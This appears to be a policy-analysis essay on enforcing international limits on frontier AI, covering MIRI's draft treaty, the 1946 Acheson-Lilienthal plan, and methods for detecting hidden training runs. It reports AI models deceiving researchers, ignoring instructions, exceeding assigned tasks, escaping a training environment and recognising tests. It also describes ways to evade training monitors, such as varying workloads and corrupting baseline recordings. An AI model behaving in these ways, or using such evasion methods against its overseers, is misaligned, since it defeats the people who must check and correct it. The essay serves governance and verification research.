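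They compare the Halt with three other scenarios: an American national project, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rate only the Halt as low-risk for loss of control. None of the four scenarios is a joint international laboratory. They mention such a laboratory only as something that might follow a Halt or operate as an exception during one.

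*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, turns the Halt into a draft treaty. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree on any major change. A technical body under it would manage the restrictions. The main limits on training are:

| Type of training | Size in FLOP | Rule |
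|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 | Banned |

States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban.

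The draft avoids two problems in Miotti's 2023 treaty. It counts operations in the 16-bit format or in whatever format the developer uses, whichever gives the higher total, so a company could not evade the limit by using lower-precision numbers. It also lets people keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had published the weights of many, which governments could not have recalled.

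As a result, the actual ceiling would be the best model in existence when the treaty took effect, plus whatever developers could add with 10^23 FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not seem clearly able to bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. That has probably changed, because models have become much more capable since then. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor what existing models were being used for, as well as look for new training runs. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring use is more invasive and might become impossible if capabilities kept advancing.

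### Banning research

Besides limiting training, Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this research into work that states must monitor and work that they must ban. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, could continue. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods from an approved list.

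Without these restrictions, the unregistered cluster of 16 chips would become a serious problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that would take the cluster two years today would take eight months after one year of progress, and less than three months after two. A single discovery can also have a large effect, as when the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Eventually, home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

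To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. That is few enough to monitor, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

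A research board would also have trouble separating safety research from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, began partly as alignment research but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A strict board would probably have banned it, while a lenient one would have allowed a large advance in useful AI. The board would have to make decisions like this for decades, about the research that is supposed to end the halt.

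### Ban first or laboratory first

The agreement has no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Miotti's treaty would have let a departing state keep its chips, so this agreement's rule is stronger if the state obeys it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

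They also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have spent years successfully solving related problems, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. States should have strong controls on misuse, and there should be "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution." The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference links the agreement to a public statement from late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

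Even Scher and colleagues at MIRI leave room for something like MAGIC, but they would impose the ban first, wait for the science and only then let a project build superintelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues would start the laboratory and the ban together, and Brundage might start the joint project before any ban. The two camps therefore disagree partly about order. In the near term, they need much of the same groundwork, such as finding the world's chips.

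The order still matters. If the laboratory comes first, it will have staff, a budget and very capable models before anyone knows how to make its next model safe. Putting the ban first avoids this, but then somebody has to do the science without training frontier models. Scher and colleagues don't fully avoid the exemption dilemma, because their technical body could authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes including safety evaluations, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. An occasional exemption for a particular experiment is much narrower than permission for a laboratory to keep building more capable systems. But enough of these experiments in one secure facility would start to look like the international project they want to postpone.

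The main difficulty with waiting is that a halt might not last long enough. If it were as fragile as the deal in *AI 2040*, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of lasting thirty years. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between keeping the ban, at the risk that a hidden project succeeds, and ending it to build superintelligence themselves. A laboratory that had made real progress on safety by then would be valuable. MIRI would answer that a laboratory built too early might kill everyone before leaders faced that choice.

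### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might also expose military or commercial secrets. Barnett and Scher list "slow AI benefits" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their own preferred scenario. The lost benefits could include medicines, and if more capable AI could have found cures sooner, a halt of several decades would lead to many preventable deaths. Work on specialised medical AI could continue under the agreement, which would reduce this loss by an unknown amount.

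Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might end up in control of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher's earlier ratings support this less clearly. They rated the risk of permanent bad government as medium for both the Halt and light regulation of private companies, and as high only for the American national project. But they do not expect light regulation to last, so the current course may well be riskier than its rating.

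A halt with no laboratory avoids one kind of concentrated power, since no organisation would have frontier systems forbidden to everyone else. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is broadly sympathetic to restraint but raises the concern that international limits tend to centralise AI development. The concern is greatest when the limits are meant to allow safety research and eventually let development resume, as the paper says they probably should. Governments may therefore have to accept some centralisation if they want the halt to end.

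MIRI's preferred way out is to make people smarter. The book's website recommends investing in enhancing adults' intelligence, though it adds that nobody has to agree with this to support a ban. Barnett and Scher also mention whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. Presumably, they hope that more intelligent people could solve alignment while still having human values.

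Nobody knows how to greatly increase an adult's intelligence either, so the remark about alchemists applies here too. But mistakes would do much less harm. A failed treatment could injure the people who volunteered for it, but doctors could stop and try something else.

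## Does a monopoly make a ceiling easier to verify?

All of these plans, including a complete halt, depend on each party being able to verify that the others obey the agreement. Inspectors would have to check authorised sites, where work at or near the ceiling is permitted, and search for hidden training runs above the ceiling. A monopoly makes checking authorised sites much easier, because there might be only one. It helps far less with finding hidden runs, because a government planning one would never have applied for permission.

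### The argument of 1946

The case for a monopoly goes back to the first months after the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State formed a committee on international control under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A panel of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the detailed plan, and the committee finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March.

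The panel decided that no system of inspection could by itself give reasonable security against countries diverting material from national atomic programmes into bombs. If a treaty let a country run a reactor for heat and power but forbade it to put the plutonium into bombs, the reactor would look much the same whether or not the country complied. The panel also thought that the ban itself would encourage countries to cheat.

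*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed transferring the dangerous work from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the law, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would not have to judge motives or wait for evidence of misuse, because the mine itself would be a "red light", as would any attempt to interfere with the Authority's plants. The report also required these signals to come early enough for other countries to act.

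According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the Authority would have spread its many plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The argument about red lights requires only that one organisation has a monopoly, however many sites it uses.

The panel had another reason for wanting the Authority to do research as well as police it. An agency that only inspected would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and good scientists would not want to work there. In 1946, for example, the plants that separated uranium at Oak Ridge were enormous and used huge amounts of power, so a similar plant would have been hard to hide. The panel pointed out that this was "not a law of nature", and that whoever was responsible for preventing atomic war had to be the first to learn of any smaller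 method. In its covering letter, in the edition titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the committee wrote that the alternative type of agency "offers little hope" of security.

This second argument applies to AI at least as well as the first. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a forbidden training run, much as a better enrichment process would have reduced the size of the plant needed at Oak Ridge. Inspectors who had never trained a large model might not realise which new methods mattered. Haydn Belfield's plan, published by the Future of Life Institute, puts the inspectors in a separate agency. This would make them more independent of the laboratory, but they would have to learn from it which methods mattered.

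### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. His version removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. It also left uranium mining and refining to private industry, which weakened the original argument, because finding a mine would no longer prove a violation if private companies could lawfully own mines.

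The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan. Under it, all countries would give up atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected the United States to be the only country with one for years. The order of the steps also favored the United States, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have withdrawn, keeping the information and all its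 bombs.

The most relevant problem for an AI ceiling is what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have shown the United States where to aim its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their existence. The proposed international monopoly wouldn't have removed this problem, because a secret mine would have served as a warning only if somebody found it, and that would still have required searching the Soviet Union. American knowledge of Soviet uranium was poor. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and couldn't exploit it quickly, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

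Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, which is roughly what the IAEA later provided. That is probably right about 1946. Monitoring known sites may be less intrusive for AI, because a meter on a data centre's power supply reveals much less than a foreign inspector inside a weapons plant. Searching for secret sites would be about as intrusive as it was in 1946.

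### What a data centre proves

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes an agency that would keep track of the biggest data centres much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium. But a data centre is weaker evidence of a violation than a uranium plant under the Acheson-Lilienthal rules, because chips have so many lawful uses. The strength of the evidence depends on how often inspectors would find the same thing in an honest country:

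odds of cheating afterwards = odds beforehand × P(find it | cheating) ÷ P(find it | honest)

Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a country is cheating, or odds of 1 to 19. In 1946, they might have expected to find an illegal mine in 50% of cheating countries and 1% of honest ones, where somebody had misunderstood the rules. Finding a mine would then multiply the odds by 50 and raise the probability of cheating to 72%. Almost every large country has big data centres, whether or not it is cheating, so finding one leaves the probability at about 5%.

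Governments could restore some of the evidential value of finding a cluster by making it illegal to own unregistered chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would for clusters of more than 16 H100s. If inspectors would find an unregistered cluster in half of the cheating countries and a quarter of the honest ones, finding one raises the probability that a country is cheating only to about 10%. If better records reduced the share of honest countries with an unregistered cluster to one in twenty, the probability would rise to 34%. An accurate register can therefore provide much of the help with verification that the monopoly was supposed to provide in 1946, and it works just as well with ten licensed developers as with one.

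*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to be hardest to draw near the middle. As a solution for nuclear fuel, it proposed "denaturing" the fuel so that countries could use it in power stations but not in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this turned out to be technically impossible. The equivalent for AI would be a chip that can run models but not train them, and nobody has made a reliable one.

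A monopoly gives inspectors a simpler question to answer at data centres outside the project. If ten companies may train models up to the ceiling, inspectors at each company have to establish how large every training run is and what methods it uses. If nobody except the project may do large-scale training, inspectors at other data centres only have to establish whether any is taking place.

### Watching the power supply

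Current instruments are best suited to that simpler question. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. A data centre serving users has no such rhythm, because their requests arrive at random.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this rhythm to detect training with a meter on the building's power supply, which can be out of the operator's reach. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper tracks it with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. On simulated data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second.

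The paper also tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was to vary the chips' workload widely from cycle to cycle, which concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But an operator would have to keep this up for weeks, and over a single day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. At the earlier pace of algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to a delay of 7 to 13 months.

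The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so a thousand data centres would produce about one false alarm a day, which an inspectorate could handle. The limitations are more worrying. The data came from a simulated data centre, and other machinery with a similar cycle can set off the alarm. The forbidden run used 90% of the computing power, while smaller training jobs counted as harmless background. A run that used a tenth of a very large data centre would presumably be harder to detect.

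Sensors on individual chips could detect smaller runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for 23.4 hours. He trained the monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm, but the rate would have to be far lower.

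The permitted work also has to be recorded on the operator's own chips, which gives the operator a chance to corrupt the recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms and still passed a test with undisguised training, so inspectors would have had little reason to suspect it.

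*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, uses counters that the chips already contain. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the method identifies training with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy drops to as low as 43% against the hardest disguised workloads. Counters are cheap, but inspectors must trust hardware that the operator holds.

These instruments would not help much inside the authorised site, because the project is meant to train models there and a permitted training run has the same pattern of activity as a forbidden one.

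### One site or ten

Adding hidden runs to the earlier formula for several risky developers shows how much the number of authorised sites matters. Let s be the yearly chance of an undetected breach at each site, n the number of sites and h the yearly chance of a hidden run somewhere else. If all of these are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ(1 − h)

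The inputs here are invented, with s at 2%.

| Chance of a hidden run elsewhere | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 42.8% |

The monopoly more than halves the total risk if inspectors are good at finding hidden runs, but removes only about a quarter of it if they are bad at it. In both cases, hidden runs account for nearly all the risk that remains with a single site. None of these figures is good enough for a ceiling that has to last. An annual risk of 11.8% means a 72% chance of at least one violation in ten years.

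The model also assumes that the monopoly has no effect on h, but it could lower or raise it. One large project might hire most of the people capable of a hidden run. But a ban would leave several companies with idle chips, skilled staff and unhappy investors, and some governments might secretly take over those companies. If the monopoly raised the chance of a hidden run from 10% to 25%, one site would be as risky as ten.

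Independence is the least realistic assumption. Ten developers would watch one another. Their staff change jobs and gossip, and each company would have a commercial reason to report a competitor that was breaking the rules. If this scrutiny halved the risk at each site, the total for ten sites would fall from 26.5% to 18.6%. It would have to cut the risk at each site by nine tenths to bring the total down to that of the single project. But the same number of inspectors would have to cover ten sites instead of one, which could push the risk at each site above 2%.

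Breaches at different sites could also have a common cause. If ten sites all used the same faulty sensor, a cheat who discovered the fault could exploit it at any of them. In the extreme case, where either all ten sites are breached or none is, a breach is no more likely with ten sites than with one.

A breach at a single project could involve every authorised chip and most of the world's best researchers, and nobody else would have a comparable system with which to respond. A breach at one of ten equal sites would involve a tenth of the chips. If each site has a 2% chance of a breach and the harm is proportional to the computing power involved, the expected harm is the same either way, because ten sites would have ten times as many breaches on average, each a tenth of the size. The monopoly is better only if even a small breach could be disastrous. Most advocates of a ceiling believe that,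 but those who think a modest overshoot would be survivable have less reason to want one site.

### The search for hidden runs

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals and conclude that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. They divide the work into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Tracking new chips looks manageable because the supply chain is concentrated. For example, only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those already in circulation when the agreement began.

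Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from Epoch AI, report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, but would still leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That is more than three times the share that Plan A expects governments to miss. Intelligence agencies would probably do better than researchers using public records, though some owners would be trying to deceive them.

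Satellites help inspectors find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. These limits apply when nobody is hiding anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

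Ten thousand H100s running efficiently would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in both MAGIC and MIRI's treaty, in three days, and 10^25 in a month. A hundred thousand would reach 10^27 in less than ten months. Satellites alone would therefore not let inspectors enforce any of the caps in these plans against a determined government. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records and whistleblowers.

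Hidden research is even harder to detect than hidden training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Some ideas work only at large scale, so a secret team would eventually want more chips, but it could make a lot of progress first.

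Scher thinks that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find covert projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, and paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. These methods work because a secret project currently needs experts from a small pool, perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide, and any recruit might talk. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a government could run a secret project with chips and a few trusted officials, and a monopoly on human talent would no longer help either.

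### Inside the one project

At the authorised site, inspectors would have to show that a laboratory full of frontier researchers was staying below the limit. They would probably start with compute logs, which record what each chip did and when. Suppose the site has 100,000 H100s and the ceiling allows training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP. The site can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a 1% error in the logs could conceal an entire run at the limit. A bigger project needs more accurate logs, because the same percentage error can hide a bigger run.

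Random checks would catch some kinds of cheating. If the project secretly used 1% of its chips all year, 300 checks of randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the project could do the same amount of computing by using all its chips for under four days, and checks at any other time would find nothing. The logs would therefore have to be continuous. Inspectors could test them by rerunning part of a recorded training run with the same code and data and checking whether they got the same model.

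In Scher's scheme, researchers would also register their training plans with inspectors in advance. An AI reviewer would read the researchers' code and report only possible violations, which would keep most of the project's secrets from the inspectors. He thinks registration would mainly prevent accidents and deprive cheats of excuses. Inspectors would need a way to confirm that the AI had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher would also station human auditors at the site full time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

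Capability tests would serve as a cross-check. If the logs showed no increase in compute but the newest model was clearly better, inspectors would look for an unrecorded run or a new method. The tests could not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a model will be from what went into it, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a dedicated team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development, separate from the staff who manage the risks. That would at least prevent the people who wanted the next run from also assessing the previous one.

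Research that improves algorithms would be the hardest activity to verify. At ordinary data centres, inspectors can treat an unfamiliar training method as suspicious. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks, because a secret team that made a discovery would want to use it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. But the project's own researchers would be expected to develop unfamiliar methods, so the check would fail at the site with the most chips.

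The project could instead measure every new method and lower its own cap to match. But a method's benefit can depend on the scale of the run, as Scher also points out, so a small experiment may underestimate it. Measuring the benefit accurately might require a run that the cap was supposed to prevent.

### Colleagues as inspectors

Researchers inside an international project could give their governments information that an outside inspectorate lacks. If Chinese and American researchers work in the same team, each government has people who know what the laboratory is doing and would notice if a thousand chips were always in use without explanation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counted this as a major benefit, since work that everyone knew about would replace the secret national work that was a constant source of fear.

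Shared work might also help to expose hidden runs elsewhere. People who have worked together know who is good, and would notice if several of the best suddenly went home and stopped answering messages. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

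How much colleagues learn about each other's work depends on the security rules. MAGIC would keep its scientists in separate compartments to prevent theft of the weights, so a researcher in one compartment would know little about work in the others. That would also make a secret training run easier to hide. The project could let auditors from each member state move freely between compartments, but those auditors would then be the most valuable recruits in the project for any spy agency.

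The same researchers would carry methods home. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that sharing knowledge with the Authority would end the American monopoly sooner. Forethought also lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of involving more countries. An algorithm may be short enough for a scientist to memorise. Suppose the project discovers methods ten times as efficient as those known outside. A returning researcher who took them to a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would let it do as much as a site with 100,000, which would have been much harder to conceal. MAGIC's non-compete clauses could not stop this if the new employer was the researcher's own government.

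Whether this matters more than the mutual knowledge depends partly on how long the ceiling lasts. In the first year or two, most visitors would take home little knowledge that a good laboratory could not work out itself, but the amount would be large after ten years of the world's best research in one place.

### What is not yet built

Much of the equipment for this exists only as a prototype. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says that chip monitoring has to move beyond demonstrations and be able to withstand attacks by states. Until it does, countries that don't trust the monitors might have to let inspectors from rival countries watch them switch off their chips. For a single project, that would mean closing the laboratory and every large data centre outside it, along with all the services they provide.

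Some of Barnett's recommendations are easier to start now. New chips could contain tamper-resistant devices that report each chip's location and shut the chip down if somebody disables the reporting. Governments could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep most chips in a few large data centres. He expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding old ones, so each year of delay adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find. States that expect a ban may also stockpile chips beforehand.

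Barnett's most serious point about a single project is that if it trained a model above the ceiling, by accident or on purpose, it could not prove to its members that it had deleted every copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and a developer could extract another from supposedly secure hardware more easily than any outsider could. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a frontier model that might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train needs only a few to run.

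If inspectors found a breach only after training had finished, a monopoly on training would no longer protect anyone. They would have to monitor everyone who might have a copy of the model, including owners of clusters far too small for satellites to spot. Inspectors would therefore need instruments quick enough to detect a breach during the training run.

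## Would the project keep to its own ceiling?

Better instruments might detect a secret breach of the ceiling, but they would not help if the project's governing body voted to raise it, as it could, because the next training run would then be legal. The project would also be the organisation best able to exceed the ceiling once governments had banned every competitor and trusted it to keep the limit.

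The ban would remove the usual excuse for going faster, that somebody else will get there first, but other pressures would remain. Governments would have joined partly for new medicines and economic growth, and patients would ask them why the laboratory had stopped advancing. Many of the researchers would have spent their careers hoping to build the most capable system in the world, and would now have the machines to do it. Ministers who had put billions into the project would want results.

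### Chernobyl and Challenger

MIRI expects the people in charge to give in to these pressures. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that they would see approving research as part of their job, or would hate to disappoint bright, eager scientists. To stay below the ceiling, they would have to turn down thousands of proposals over several decades, while the scientists promised them a cure for cancer.

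The evidence comes from two disasters in 1986. According to the website, the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a dangerous safety test because they had already aborted it three times, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Three delays therefore seem to be "the human limit". If an AI safety test failed three times, the project would go ahead on the fourth attempt.

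The website's own notes are more careful about Chernobyl and Challenger. Engineers ran the Chernobyl test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 without getting a useful result, so nobody had been refusing to run it on safety grounds. The pressure in 1986 came from a further delay, after which the operators expected to be fired if they did not finish. NASA had postponed Challenger's launch three times and scrubbed it once, but one of those postponements came a month earlier and was due to a different mission. The authors also admit knowing less about institutions than about AI.

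The events of the night before Challenger's launch support MIRI's argument better than the number of delays does. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe.

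MIRI chose these two disasters for the way they ended, so they can show that organisations sometimes give in to this kind of pressure, but not how often. To estimate the frequency, somebody would have to look at every launch and test that managers had postponed several times. These include the shuttle flight just before Challenger's, by Columbia, which flew safely after NASA postponed its launch at least five times in December 1985 and January 1986.

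MIRI's argument also depends on each refusal making the next one harder. Suppose the project asks its governing body ten times for permission to pass the ceiling before that is safe, and the body has a 1% chance of wrongly agreeing each time. The total risk is about 10%. If each refusal adds one percentage point to the chance of giving in next time, the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.90) ≈ 43%

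With only five requests, it would be 14%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest a simple precaution. The treaty could limit how often the project may make requests.

### Bodies that kept refusing

Some organisations have resisted pressure for a long time. In September 1960 an American drug company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept finding the application incomplete, despite heavy pressure from the company. She was still refusing in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application the following March. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug needed the FDA's approval before it could be sold.

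The International Whaling Commission has refused for much longer. In its early decades, most members were whaling countries, and they repeatedly set catch limits too high for whales to recover. Many countries with no whaling industry joined later, and in 1982 the commission voted to stop commercial whaling. The ban is still in place because raising a catch limit above zero takes three quarters of the votes. Japan tried for years to lift it, lost a final vote in 2018 and left the commission in 2019.

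These cases don't refute MIRI's argument, since they are as carefully chosen as the two disasters. But they suggest that refusal lasts when the people deciding don't stand to gain from going ahead. Kelsey had no drug to sell, and most of the countries that kept the whaling ban had no whalers. At Chernobyl and NASA, the people deciding worked for organisations that wanted to go ahead. The whaling commission is especially useful because it failed while the whaling countries controlled it and held firm after they lost control. It also shows that a determined member can leave.

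### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies are a closer comparison, because they already set limits for themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

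OpenAI did this with rivals close behind, so a body without rivals should find it easier. But OpenAI was only deciding whether to release a model it had already trained. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been above a capability ceiling, OpenAI would have breached the ceiling before anyone tested the model. OpenAI also had other products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A project at its ceiling could not expect to release a better model later.

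OpenAI's pause in training is more relevant. The company says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it now wants all leading laboratories to accept shared limits. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

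As a measure of progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word. A model that gave every word a probability of one tenth would score 10, and lower scores mean better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, which would help a governing body under pressure. But a developer can make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning, or by letting it reason for longer, without improving its perplexity. A project that had promised to stay above a certain perplexity could therefore keep its promise and still exceed the capability ceiling.

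Anthropic had made a firmer promise than OpenAI, but dropped it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans, public goals and regular risk reports. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

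The argument about competitors would not apply to a project with a monopoly, but another of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave would. The company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the result was still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

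A single project would have the same trouble deciding whether a model had reached a threshold, though it would have time to finish the trial because nobody would be overtaking it. If the result was ambiguous, the governing body could take the cautious view, as Anthropic says it did in such cases when it added the safeguards anyway. But a governing body that wanted to proceed could instead decide that nobody had proved the model was over the limit.

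Anthropic also slowed down later in the year, without a binding promise. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones.

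*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause therefore uses up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A single project with a monopoly could wait six years without losing its lead to anyone who obeyed the ban.

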